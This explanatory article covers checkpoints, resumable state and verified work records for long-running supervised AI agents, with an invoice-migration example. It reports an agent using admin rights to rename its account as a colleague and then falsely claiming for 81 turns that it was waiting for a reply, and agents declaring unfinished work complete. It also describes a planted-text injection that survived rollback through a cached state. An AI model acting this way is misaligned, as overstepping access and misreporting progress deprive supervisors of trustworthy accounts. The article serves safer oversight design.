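# Checkpoints, resumable state and bounded exploration for supervised AI agents

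## Agents, supervisors and the problem of interrupted work

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing an action, carrying it out through software tools, reading the result and choosing again. Companies and laboratories now give agents tasks that run for hours or days. A supervisor sets the task, answers the agent's requests and accepts or rejects the work. These long runs are often interrupted because a machine fails, a budget runs out, the agent needs an answer from someone who has gone home, or the supervisor discovers that something went wrong hours earlier. Checkpoints, resumable state and bounded exploration are engineering methods for storing a run so that it can continue, recording how far its results can be trusted, and limiting what the agent may try before a person checks its work.

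### The loop and the software around it

On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, does the rest. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), a paper on persistent workspaces for teams of agents, describes the harness as the scaffolding that turns one-off text generation into a loop with tools and state. Some researchers count the harness as part of the agent, but it helps to treat the harness separately because engineers can make it apply the same rule every time, which nobody can promise of a model.

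*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one such loop. The harness first loads the instructions and the list of tools, which are functions the model may call, such as reading a file or sending an e-mail. It then assembles the conversation so far, sends it to the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. Before the next round, it condenses the conversation if its length has passed a threshold. The loop ends when the model gives an answer instead of calling another tool, and no step checks whether the work is finished.

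The harness has to condense because a model can take in only so much text at once, its context window, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the constraint as a budget:

$$C \ge S + M + T + H + R$$

Here C is the size of the window, S the standing instructions, M material from memory or retrieved documents, T the tool descriptions, H the history of the run and R the space reserved for the reply. In a long run, H is the term that keeps growing, because every tool result, error message and retry adds to it. According to the guide, the model does worse work as the window fills: it stops following instructions from the start of the run, retries what has already failed, or drifts away from its goal. The history can be condensed to free space. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, notes that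 summaries use fewer tokens than raw history but can omit or distort important state.

The conversation is therefore a poor place to keep the only record of a run, but the harness can keep a separate one. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a harness for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It counts the actions left in the budget, the unsaved edits in each window and the identical calls that have failed, none of which are visible in a screenshot.

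Tools can also change things that the harness does not store. A payment or an e-mail is an external effect, which restoring the agent's saved state does not undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. Logged into the company chat as administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes. Only two of those actions, renaming the account and sending the message, changed anything outside the agent, and even a perfect restore of its memory would not undo them.

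### Two hundred invoices

Suppose an agent has to move 200 supplier invoices to a new accounting system. It enters each invoice, compares the total in the system with the total on the document, and e-mails the supplier when they disagree. At 2 minutes per invoice, the job takes 6 hours 40 minutes. If one invoice in ten has a real disagreement, the agent sends 20 e-mails. One supervisor, taking 3 minutes to check each invoice against the original, would need 10 hours to check them all, which is longer than the agent's work takes.

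The entries and the e-mails are external effects, unlike the agent's notes and its conversation. The conversation for the whole run will not fit in the context window. The window holds 200,000 tokens, and everything except history takes up 40,000 of them. Each invoice adds 4,000 tokens of history, so the window is full after 40 invoices. The harness has to condense the history several times before the run ends, and each time it may lose a detail, such as that the supplier has not yet replied about invoice 17.

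### How long the tasks are in 2026

The usual yardstick is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. The figure measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

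Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, estimate that these horizons double about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves are. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

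A 50% success rate is also a low standard for invoices. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam used internal data from Google and OpenAI to calculate the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. The result was about nine minutes of human work at Google and 16 at OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the best figures for work that people hand over to agents. In October, the company's agents completed without intervention an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%. It adds that the mix of tasks changed over that period, so part of the rise may reflect researchers learning what to delegate. Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI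 agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, contrasts that 79% with a 75% failure rate on complex coding for inference, the running of trained models.

More than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks still needed a person or failed, and that person has little time for each one. OpenAI measured an average daily runtime of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher. That is about 46 hours of agent activity a day, more than anyone can watch as it happens.

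### Four ways a run stops

A run crashes when something it depends on fails, such as the machine, the network or the service that supplies the model. METR launches about 1,000 runs to evaluate one model. In theory these take a day, but METR often has to restart because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Some crashes are hard to spot. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, and found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had killed the directing agent. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

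If every crash sends the agent back to the first invoice, the cost grows faster than the task. Let p be the chance of a crash during any one invoice, independent of the others, and N the number of invoices. The agent will on average start work on

$$\frac{(1-p)^{-N} - 1}{p}$$

invoices before it gets N through in a row. With p at 0.5% and N at 200 that is 345 invoices, or 11.5 hours instead of 6 hours 40 minutes. At 1% it is 646 invoices and 21.5 hours. If the harness stores progress after every invoice, the average falls to N/(1 − p), which is 201 or 202. The formula leaves out the external effects. After a crash at invoice 150 the accounting system holds 150 entries and 15 suppliers have had an e-mail, and an agent that starts afresh may enter and send all of it again.

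An exhausted limit is different because starting again may never succeed. If the budget covers only 160 of 200 invoices, a second run with the same budget also stops at 160. The supervisor has to budget for a new run of all 200, which brings the total processed to 360, whereas a resumed run would need to process only 40 more. Wang and colleagues found budget exhaustion in 18 of the 95 failed runs they studied in full. They also observe that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a budget may run out because it was too small or because the agent kept repeating steps without making progress. The context window is also a limit, and a model may stop before reaching it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks prematurely as it neared the end of its window. Anthropic added context resets to the harness, and cautions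 that such fixes become outdated as models improve.

A run can also be interrupted without any failure, because the agent has to wait for a person. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. During these waits, the agent's process may restart, a message may arrive twice or never, and the supplier may raise the price. In the invoice example, suppose the agent reaches invoice 60 on a Friday evening, finds new bank details for a supplier and asks whether to accept them. If the state of the run exists only in a running program's memory, a routine restart over the weekend erases two hours of the agent's work. The supervisor's answer on Monday is then useless, because the run it was meant for no longer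 exists.

An error noticed late usually does the most damage, mostly by taking up people's time. Wang and colleagues traced failures back to the step where the fault first entered. In the 88 runs where they could measure this, the fault entered a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom followed after a median of another 67% of the run. These are first estimates, because a language model did the annotating and the tasks were question answering and programming in sandboxes. Applied to the invoices, they put the fault at invoice 36 and its discovery at about invoice 170. Suppose the agent starts to mistake the amount before tax for the total at invoice 36. Every comparison from then on fails, and 135 suppliers get an e-mail about a discrepancy that does not exist. Rechecking those 135 invoices takes the supervisor 6 hours 45 minutes, assuming someone can tell where the error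 began; otherwise, all 170 invoices are suspect.

In 68 of the 95 failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, they judged that the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it. They read the runs but did not rerun any, yet the proportion is a good reason not to assume that restoring a saved state will fix a failed run.

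### What checkpoints, work states and limits each contribute

A checkpoint is a stored record of a run at one moment, from which the run can continue. Because it keeps progress, it deals directly with the crash and the weekend wait. But it also keeps any errors made so far, so a checkpoint taken at invoice 100 contains the mistake about tax.

The harness records each invoice's work state as attempted, partially complete or complete, based on the checks the invoice has passed rather than the agent's report. After a crash at invoice 150, the supervisor might find 130 complete, 12 partially complete and 8 attempted with an unknown outcome. Checking those 20 open cases takes an hour. Without the record, the supervisor would have to look for them among all 150 invoices, which takes seven and a half hours. Anthropic used a similar but simpler method in an experiment with long coding runs. One agent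 broke a product specification into a list of tasks, and another implemented the features one at a time, leaving written material for the next session to continue from.

Limits cap how much the agent can spend or damage before someone checks its work. Suppose the harness stops the run after ten e-mails until the supervisor has read them. By invoice 35 the agent has sent three, all justified. Its mistake about tax then makes it send a wrong one for every invoice, and the run stops at invoice 42 with seven wrong e-mails sent instead of 135. The harness can enforce this limit by counting e-mails, without any rules about tax. But the run has to be resumable from a checkpoint, because operators have a strong reason to set limits too high if reaching one means losing the run.

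Computer scientists worked out how to recover failed programs on networks of machines long before language-model agents existed. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, divides their methods into two families. Checkpoint-based methods only restore a saved state. Log-based methods also record each nondeterministic event, meaning one that might turn out differently on a second run, so that the recovering program can retrace its path. A model's reply is such an event, so the old methods carry over to that extent. Agents add two new problems. The first is that a retried request may not match the original. A conventional program sends the same request again, and the receiving system can recognise the duplicate. An agent's model rewrites the request, perhaps in other words, and as Wang and colleagues point out, an identifier derived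 from the first version may not match the second. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that such retries can repeat irreversible effects after a restore, and found that only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any rollback mechanism. The second problem is that stored state can be intact but wrong. A conventional integrity check confirms only that nobody has altered or damaged an item, so the agent's mistaken note that "total" means the amount before tax would pass the check on every restore.

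## What to save, and how often

Engineers have to choose what goes into a checkpoint before they know how the run will fail. Wu, Chang and colleagues report in *Crab* (2026) that most hosted agent platforms restore only the conversation by default. For each of two agents, they took 100 command-line tasks that the agent could solve, crashed every run once at a random point, and restored only the chat history. One agent finished 13% of its tasks correctly and the other 8%, because later commands needed files and running programs that the conversation mentioned but did not contain.

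### The parts of a checkpoint

For the 200 invoices, a complete checkpoint has seven parts.

| Part | What happens without it after a crash at invoice 150 |
|---|---|
| Messages | The agent has lost the supervisor's instructions and every answer since. |
| Plan and work record | The agent cannot tell finished invoices from unfinished ones. |
| Files and running processes | Commands fail, or act on files from an earlier point in the run. |
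| Pending approvals | The supervisor's answer about new bank details reaches a run that is no longer waiting for it. |
| Log of external effects | The agent enters invoices and e-mails suppliers a second time. |
| Budget spent | The counter restarts at zero, so every crash renews the full budget. |
| Versions of model, prompt and code | The resumed agent may misread results that an older version produced. |

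It is easy to forget to save how much of its budget a run has used. If a run has a $50 limit and its counter restarts at zero after each crash, three crashes let it spend almost $200. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for evaluating AI systems, once had this problem. According to the institute's *Agent Checkpointing*, checkpoints from older versions still resume with usage at zero, while newer ones restore the count and exclude the time the run was down.

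A missing version number can cause unnoticed damage. Van Dongen (2026), in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, gives the example of a tool that scores transactions for fraud from 0 to 10. The agent stores a 10, the worst score, and the run pauses for approval. Meanwhile, an engineer replaces the tool with one that scores from 0 to 100. When the agent resumes, it reads the stored 10 on the new scale and treats the transaction as nearly harmless.

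Some of these records must stay unchanged during a rollback, a return to an earlier checkpoint that discards what the agent did afterwards. Suppose the supervisor discovers the mistake about tax at invoice 170 and rolls the run back to invoice 35. The agent's notes and files should go back, but the log still has to list the 135 wrong e-mails, and the money is still gone. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime for agents that follows this rule. A restore keeps the records of human decisions and external effects, and a new run forked from an old checkpoint cannot regain a permission that somebody has since revoked.

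The system also needs to save a count of how often the agent has used each approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how an agent that retries or resumes after a crash can carry out one approved action several times, each time under a fresh single-use token. The remedy is to keep the count in permanent storage outside the prompt, where a rollback cannot erase it.

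### One crash under three designs

Suppose an agent runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a background program turns scanned invoices into text. The agent reads invoice 150, enters it in the accounting system and e-mails the supplier about a disagreement. The mail server accepts the e-mail, but the machine crashes before the harness can record that. The crash wipes the machine's memory but not its disk.

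LangGraph, a library from LangChain, takes snapshots at step boundaries. An engineer describes the agent as a graph of steps, called nodes, and the library runs them in rounds. After each round, it saves the current values of the agent's variables, the nodes due to run next and a pointer to the previous snapshot, as LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains. If several nodes run in parallel and one fails, LangGraph keeps the results of the others.

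After the crash, something has to call the graph again with the identifier of the interrupted run. LangGraph then loads the last snapshot and, according to LangChain, restarts from the beginning of the node that stopped. If one node handles a whole invoice, the agent enters invoice 150 and sends the e-mail a second time. If entering and e-mailing are separate nodes, only the e-mail goes out twice. In both cases the program that reads scans is gone, because the snapshot covers the agent's variables but not the operating system underneath. *DeltaBox* (2026), which proposes fast sandbox snapshots, points out this limit.

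In "exit" mode, LangGraph saves only when the graph stops, so if the machine crashes, there is no snapshot of the run and the agent starts again at invoice 1. In "async" mode, it saves while the next step runs, with a small risk that the newest snapshot is missing after a crash. Only "sync" mode finishes each save before the next step begins.

Durable execution systems rebuild the run from a log instead of loading a snapshot. In Temporal, one such system, engineers split a program into workflow code, which makes the decisions, and activities, which call models, send e-mails or do anything else that might have a different result if repeated. A separate service logs when it schedules each activity and when the activity finishes. If a time limit passes without a result, the service hands the work to another machine, which replays the program by running the workflow code from the start and taking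 the results of finished activities from the log.

In the invoice example, the replay passes through the first 149 invoices without calling a model or sending anything. For invoice 150, the log holds a finished entry and an e-mail attempt with no result, so Temporal tries the e-mail again. The replay does not restart the reading program, because the log lists the command that started it as finished.

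Replay works only if the workflow code requests the same activities in the same order every time. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* gives the example of a program that generates a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. The original run generates 84 and waits, but the replay generates 14 and skips the wait, so its requests no longer match the log and it cannot continue. A language model's output is also unpredictable, so calls to it belong in activities. Mistral's *Events* describes the same design in the company's workflow product.

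Crab, built by Wu and colleagues, saves the sandbox itself. A coordinator sits between the agent and the model and treats every request to the model as the end of a turn. An inspector uses a monitor inside the Linux kernel to work out which files and processes have changed since the last checkpoint. An engine then saves the files, the processes, both or neither while the model is still writing its reply. If the reply arrives first, the coordinator holds it until the checkpoint is complete.

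After the crash, Crab restores the files together with the reading program and its memory. The coordinator logs every command before passing it on, so it finds the one command without a result and issues it again. If that command sent the e-mail, the supplier gets a second one here too. In all three designs, the system's own records don't show whether the mail server accepted the first e-mail. Preventing the duplicate requires help from the receiving system, which could, for example, recognise a repeated request by an identifier called an idempotency key.

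In crash tests by Wu and colleagues, Crab recovered every task, and running time stayed within 1.9% of a run without a crash. Restoring only the chat and files, without any processes, recovered 28% of the command-line tasks for one agent and 42% for the other. The same method recovered every task in a code-repair set, because those runs rarely depend on a program that stays running. The success criteria cover only what is inside the sandbox, so Crab's 100% recovery rate does not extend to e-mails and payments.

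The agent can't be relied on to repair the damage itself. In a smaller test with 50 tasks, Wu and colleagues compared recorded model replies with a live model that could react to what was missing. The live model raised the success rate from 6% to 28% when only the chat was restored, but lowered it from 48% to 34% when the files were restored too, apparently because its repairs moved the run further from its original course.

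Saving everything after every turn also recovered all tasks, but with 96 sandboxes on one machine it made runs take up to 3.78 times as long. Crab avoids most of that work because more than three quarters of turns change nothing that a later step needs. Its inspector missed no changes in 2,063 turns that the researchers labelled by hand.

### The case against snapshots

The argument that snapshots are not enough comes mainly from companies that sell replay systems. Van Dongen, who writes for the vendor Restate, argues that checkpoints recover completed work but leave 80% of the hard work to the developer. The 80% is not based on any measurement, but several of the specific complaints are valid.

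A snapshot records the state at a boundary, but not how far the code got after it. Suppose a tool calls a service, sends an e-mail and then writes to a database. If the process dies after the e-mail, a restart from the boundary calls the service and sends the e-mail again. LangChain's own documentation acknowledges this and advises engineers to wrap each such operation in a "task", whose stored result LangGraph reads back on resuming. Following that advice means building a small replay log inside a snapshot system, so this part of the dispute between snapshots and replay logs is largely about what happens by default.

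The complaint that a library stops when its process crashes is harder to answer. Something outside the process has to detect the crash, confirm that the old process has ended, and restart the run. Otherwise, a process that was only frozen may resume and enter invoices alongside its replacement. Preventing this requires a lock that admits one writer at a time, since snapshots can't prevent it however carefully an engineer divides the nodes.

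Replay is not inherently better than snapshots at handling version changes. It compares the order of the requested steps with the log, and the new fraud tool leaves that order unchanged, so a replay would accept the old result of 10 too. Restate avoids this by keeping each run on the version of the code it started with. A snapshot system could store a version number and resume only if it matches.

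Replay also doesn't restore the sandbox, which is a serious gap for an agent that works mostly through files and commands. The designs can be combined, and Temporal's *Durable AI* lists an integration that runs LangGraph agents inside Temporal workflows. For the invoices, a log of every entry and e-mail matters most, and a sandbox snapshot can restore the program that reads them. Independent checks such as *Resume Means Resume* (2026) are a better guide to how particular frameworks behave than the frameworks' own documentation.

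### Two systems in use

Anthropic first built Managed Agents, its hosted service for long-running agents, with the harness, the sandbox and the session log in one container. When a container failed, the session was lost. When one stopped responding, engineers could not tell a bug in the harness from a network fault, and they could hardly inspect the container because it often held users' data.

The company then moved the session log, an append-only record of everything that happens in a run, out of both the harness and the sandbox. The harness writes each event to the log as it happens. If the harness fails, a new one starts with the session's identifier, fetches the log and continues from the last event. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, and if the model retries, the harness can create a new container from a standard recipe. Anthropic describes no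 step that copies the old container's files into the new one, so work is safer if the agent regularly saves it outside the container, for example by pushing code to a repository.

The separation also keeps access tokens where the sandbox cannot reach them, so a snapshot of the sandbox would not contain them. It shortened the median wait for the first word of a response by about 60%, because many sessions never need a container.

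Inspect instead saves three classes of data: the state of the main agent, such as its messages; the files in chosen sandbox directories; and the evaluation's own data store and event history. According to its documentation, it does not save running tools, the memory of running processes or external side effects. This is close to the chat-and-files method in Wu and colleagues' tests, which worked well for code repair but badly for command-line work with background programs. UK AISI leaves the agent to handle the loss of anything not saved.

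By default, Inspect saves a checkpoint every 500,000 tokens, but users can set the interval in turns or minutes instead. It always waits for the end of a turn, so a ten-minute command delays the next checkpoint until the command finishes. For each checkpoint, Inspect writes the data first and a small record file last. It treats a checkpoint as valid only if that file exists, and when it resumes, it discards anything a crash left half-written.

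When Inspect resumes a run, it writes the saved files into a new sandbox with full administrator rights, so it checks them first. It rejects, for instance, any program that would run with its owner's privileges, so an agent that builds one in a saved directory makes its own run impossible to resume. Inspect also refuses to resume if the list of saved directories has changed since the crash.

Some of Inspect's defaults suit evaluations better than supervised work. When a checkpoint fails, Inspect logs a warning and continues, because it treats durability as "a nicety, not a correctness requirement". After a successful run, it deletes the checkpoints. For the invoices, an engineer would set it to stop at the first failed checkpoint and to keep the checkpoints for later review. One of its two storage methods writes unencrypted archives, so customer data from the sandbox would need to be protected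 by other means.

### The interval between checkpoints

Saving often costs time at every save, and saving rarely costs more work at every crash. John W. Young worked out a compromise for ordinary programs in 1974, and his formula is still the usual starting point. Let C be the time one checkpoint takes, M the mean time between failures and T the time between checkpoints. Saving takes up a fraction C/T of the run. A failure comes once every M on average, typically halfway between two checkpoints, so the program repeats T/2 of work, a fraction T/(2M). The total waste is

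$$W(T) = \frac{C}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

The waste is smallest where its derivative, −C/T² + 1/(2M), is zero, which gives

$$T = \sqrt{2CM}, \qquad W = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{M}}$$

At that point the two kinds of waste are equal. *Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines* (2009) notes that the average loss is T/2 for any pattern of failures, as long as failures are independent of when the program saves. The time needed to restart adds to the waste but is the same for every T, so in this approximation it does not change the best interval.

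If a checkpoint takes 5 seconds and the machine fails every 4 hours (14,400 seconds), T is the square root of 144,000, or 379 seconds (about 6.3 minutes), and the waste is about 2.6%. The agent would save after every third invoice. Saving after every invoice would raise the waste to 4.6%, adding about 8 minutes to a job of 6 hours 40 minutes.

The formula needs only rough inputs, which helps because few people know how often their agents fail. If the estimate of M is wrong by a factor of four, T is wrong by a factor of two and the waste rises by only a quarter, from 2.6% to 3.3%. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a language-model training run on 504 graphics processors, found intervals about three times the optimum in two phases of the run. In a later phase the operators saved every 81.5 minutes, and the waste was 1.82%, against a theoretical minimum of 1.72%. The approximation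 becomes inaccurate when failures are so frequent that M is not much larger than C, and it assumes that both stay constant, as *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) notes.

Unlike simulations, agents spend much of their time waiting for a model, and a harness can save during the wait. *Belayer* (2026), a system for training agents, therefore compares the repeated work a checkpoint is expected to prevent with only the part of the checkpointing time that does not overlap with the wait. In Crab, agents' median delay from checkpoints was zero. If the delay from a checkpoint falls from 5 seconds to 0.1, Young's interval falls to 54 seconds, less than half the time an invoice takes, and the harness may as well save whenever something has changed.

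The amount of work a checkpoint protects can also poorly predict the time it saves. *RippleCP* (2026) measured both for coding agents. The first checkpoint saved 100 seconds per task. A second one, a step later, protected 41.8 seconds of work but made the task 1.1 seconds slower.

### Before an effect and after a check

Young's formula counts only the time spent repeating work. A repeated e-mail takes seconds but may confuse a supplier, and a repeated payment costs money. The harness should therefore also save just before every external effect, whatever interval the formula gives.

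That record has to include the exact request, because a resumed agent that rewrites the e-mail may produce one that the mail system cannot match to the first. If the harness has stored the text and an identifier, marked as about to be sent, the only unknown after a crash is whether the e-mail was sent. The harness can then check the outbox or send the identical request. It also stores the result when it arrives.

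A full checkpoint takes 5 seconds, so saving one before each of the 200 entries and 20 e-mails would take 18 minutes in total. Writing one line to a log before each action is enough, as long as the line reaches the disk before the agent sends the request. In Shah and Kathrotia's test software, checking and recording an action added a median of 22 microseconds.

The other good moment to save is after a check has passed, because the harness then has evidence that the state is sound. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) models an agent that works for k steps, has a verifier check the result, and returns to the previous checkpoint if the check fails. If a check costs c steps and each step has a small chance β of an error, the best k is approximately

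$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\beta}}$$

This is Young's formula without the 2, because a failed check discards all the work between two saves, while a crash loses half of it on average. If a check takes a quarter as long as an invoice and one invoice in a hundred goes wrong, the agent should check and save after every five invoices. The formula assumes that the check never accepts a wrong result.

An error that passes the checks may be much older than the newest checkpoint by the time anyone sees it. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, conclude that when detection is very slow, the interval between checkpoints should be at least as long as the detection delay. By contrast, *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) concludes that Young's formula holds for any delay that is short compared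 with the time between errors. That can work only if the program still has a checkpoint from before the error. Agents' faults often surface most of a run later, so keeping old checkpoints is more practical than saving less often, especially as the 200 invoices produce at most a few hundred checkpoints.

### When a restore is incomplete

A harness can restore everything it saved and still put the agent in the wrong state. This can happen when the conversation is condensed during a long run. Suppose the supervisor said at the start that the agent must not write to three suppliers that the company is in a legal dispute with. If a summary made at invoice 40 leaves out that instruction, every later checkpoint of the condensed conversation will lack it, and so will an agent restored from any of them.

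Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which software that condenses conversations kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints, and usually did worse than leaving the conversation alone. A separate pass that extracted and pinned the constraints preserved most of them. Coding agents that replaced old tool results with placeholders, and left the remaining text unchanged, solved as many tasks as agents that summarised, and cost less. The checkpoint should therefore include the full transcript as well as the summary, as in Managed Agents, where the harness can fetch any part of the original log. The supervisor's constraints also need a separate record.

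A rollback may also not undo changes to long-term memory. LangChain uses a separate store for facts that an agent should remember across conversations, and LangGraph's checkpoints don't include that store. If the agent saved its mistaken tax rule there at invoice 36, rolling back to invoice 35 doesn't remove it.

Deleted text can also remain in the software that runs the model, where it is harder to notice. As a model processes text, it computes intermediate values for each token, and the serving software often stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. If an application deletes part of a conversation but continues the same session with the old cache, the deleted text still affects the model's output.

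In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether this changes what agents do. An agent had to gather material, choose a recipient and deliver a sensitive document. It encountered text an attacker had planted, which named a different recipient. The application rejected that branch and deleted it from the transcript. Zhang and Yang then had the model make the decision twice from identical new input, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the approved transcript.

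With the old cache, the document went to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases, even though the attacker's text was absent from the request in all 63; with the rebuilt cache, it never did. Planted text that only mentioned the recipient changed the decision in 7 of 21 cases, compared with 10 of 21 for an outright command. Replacing only the attacker's words in the deleted branch with neutral words of the same length eliminated all 25 changes, so the words themselves were the cause. LangGraph's rollback feature did not help because it restores the transcript but leaves the cache unchanged.

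The 25 of 63 is not a rate to expect in practice, because the cases are every combination of seven open-weight models, three ways of planting the text and three strengths of wording. Three of the models account for 24 of the 25 changes, and three others never changed their decision. The leak occurs only if the application keeps a session's cache across the rollback. It does not affect serving software that reuses a cache only for text present in the new request, such as vLLM's automatic prefix cache. How commercial providers handle caches behind their interfaces is unknown.

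Three methods stopped the leak without a server restart: rebuilding the cache from the approved transcript, cutting it back to the rollback point, and restoring a saved copy. For commercial models whose cache is hidden, Shah and Kathrotia advise resending the whole prompt, either without using any state on the server or with a changed opening so that no old cache matches. They also recommend that each rollback record link the restored files, transcript and memory to one cache identifier and list the external effects that had already happened.

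## Recording work as attempted, partially complete or complete

A harness can restore every message and file of a run and still have no record of which work is finished. Agents often get this wrong when asked. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes an experiment in which agents built a copy of the claude.ai website over many sessions. Late in a project, an agent starting a new session would often see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the job done. When Anthropic later asked agents to grade their own work, they praised it confidently even where a person could see that it was mediocre. One agent working alone built a program for making video games in which the characters appeared on screen but did not respond to key presses.

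An agent sometimes reports that a task is complete without having looked at the whole task. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to enter the host cities of 21 machine-learning conferences in a spreadsheet and claimed to be finished after 8. A separate check of the cells rejected the claim, and the agent continued until it had entered all 21. The harness's final message is also weak evidence of completion, because a harness can print an answer after its agent has died.

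The supervisor therefore needs a record of each piece of work that the agent can read but cannot change.

### The fields of a work record

A work item is the smallest piece of a task that has its own acceptance checks and its own recorded state. In the invoice job, each invoice is one item, and an engineer might write four checks for it:

- **Entry:** the accounting system holds exactly one entry for this supplier and invoice number, and its lines match the scan.
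- **Comparison:** a program outside the agent compares the total in the system with the total on the document and gets the same result as the agent.
- **E-mail:** if the totals differ, the outbox holds exactly one e-mail to the supplier about it; if they agree, it holds none.
- **Approval:** if the supplier's bank details are new, the supervisor has approved them.

These checks test what the entry contains as well as whether it exists. Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *StructureClaw*, which tested agents that model and analyse building structures. In 1,350 runs where the agents had only general guidance, 87.0% produced a structural model, but 25.0% produced one that matched the reference, and 22.0% passed every check. Strict matching may explain some of the gap, because it can reject a valid design that divides the structure differently. Even so, marking every run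 that produced a model as complete would have been wrong for most of those runs.

A check can also have results other than pass and fail. Qin and colleagues add "inapplicable", when the item does not need the check, and "unavailable", when the check should have produced a result but did not. The approval check is inapplicable to an invoice with the usual bank details, so the invoice can be complete without it. The entry check is unavailable while the accounting system is down, and the invoice cannot be complete until that check gives a result.

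Invoice 150, where the crash left the harness unsure whether the e-mail had gone out, would have this record:

| Field | Invoice 150 after the crash |
|---|---|
| Item | Invoice 150, with the version of the scan |
| State | Partially complete |
| Acceptance checks | Entry: pass. Comparison: pass. E-mail: no result yet. Approval: inapplicable. |
| Evidence | The entry's number, both totals as the checking program read them, and the time of each check |
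| Remaining parts | E-mail to the supplier |
| Attempts | One entry; one e-mail, with its exact text and identifier |
| Last known outcome | E-mail: unknown |

The state and the last known outcome need separate fields. The state depends on which checks have passed, while the outcome describes how the latest attempt ended. For example, an invoice can be entered correctly even though nobody knows what happened to the e-mail that goes with it.

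The evidence should let someone else repeat the check. StructAgent, from Wu and Zhu's team, stores the method, reason, evidence and step number with each confirmed requirement. StructureClaw links each validation to the version of the structural model it examined. A later change creates a new version and leaves the old record unaltered. Linking invoice checks to invoice versions in the same way would show a supervisor if someone had edited invoice 150 since the check.

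### Who may change the state

The agent may propose that an item is complete, but only a separate check may record it as complete. The agent can't edit this check or write its result. The check can be an ordinary program, as for the invoices, or a second model with its own instructions.

| Change | Who records it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Not started to attempted | Harness | The agent is about to take its first action on the item |
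| Attempted to partially complete | Checker | At least one part has passed, and the record lists the rest |
| Attempted or partially complete to complete | Checker | Every applicable check has passed, and the record holds the evidence |
| Complete to a lower state | Checker or supervisor | A later check fails, or the supervisor finds an error |

The table leaves out the agent's proposal because the proposal only triggers the checks. It also leaves out the supervisor's acceptance, which belongs in its own field because an invoice can pass all four checks before anyone has looked at it.

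Engineers easily forget the last row. While correcting invoice 151, the agent might overwrite the entry for invoice 150, which would stay "complete" in the record even though it is now wrong. StructAgent checks requirements each time its acting part hands back control, and again when its planning part reports that the whole task is done. Wu and Zhu's team found that it still sometimes missed later actions that had undone earlier progress. A program can rerun all the invoice checks at the end of the run with little computation.

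Verifiers also make mistakes. Wu, Zhu and colleagues compared StructAgent's verifier with the benchmark's scoring on 354 runs of desktop tasks. It recognised 81% of the successful runs, against 67% for a verifier that saw only screenshots. But the published scores imply that more than a quarter of the runs it accepted had failed, about the same share as for the screenshot-only verifier.

The quality of the check depends mostly on what it can inspect. StructAgent's verifier can search a file for text, read the browser's address, test spreadsheet cells or run a command from a read-only list. Each of these probes returns true, false or no result. In 100 cases where this verifier disagreed with a screenshot-only one about a step, the verifier with probes was right in 63 and the screenshot-only one in 31, with 6 unclear. The screenshot-only verifier was right when a probe had read out-of-date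 information or matched the wrong thing. When a probe returns no result, StructAgent has a model judge from what it can see. That is reasonable for a desktop benchmark, but an invoice task should stay open until the accounting system can be checked.

### When nobody knows the outcome

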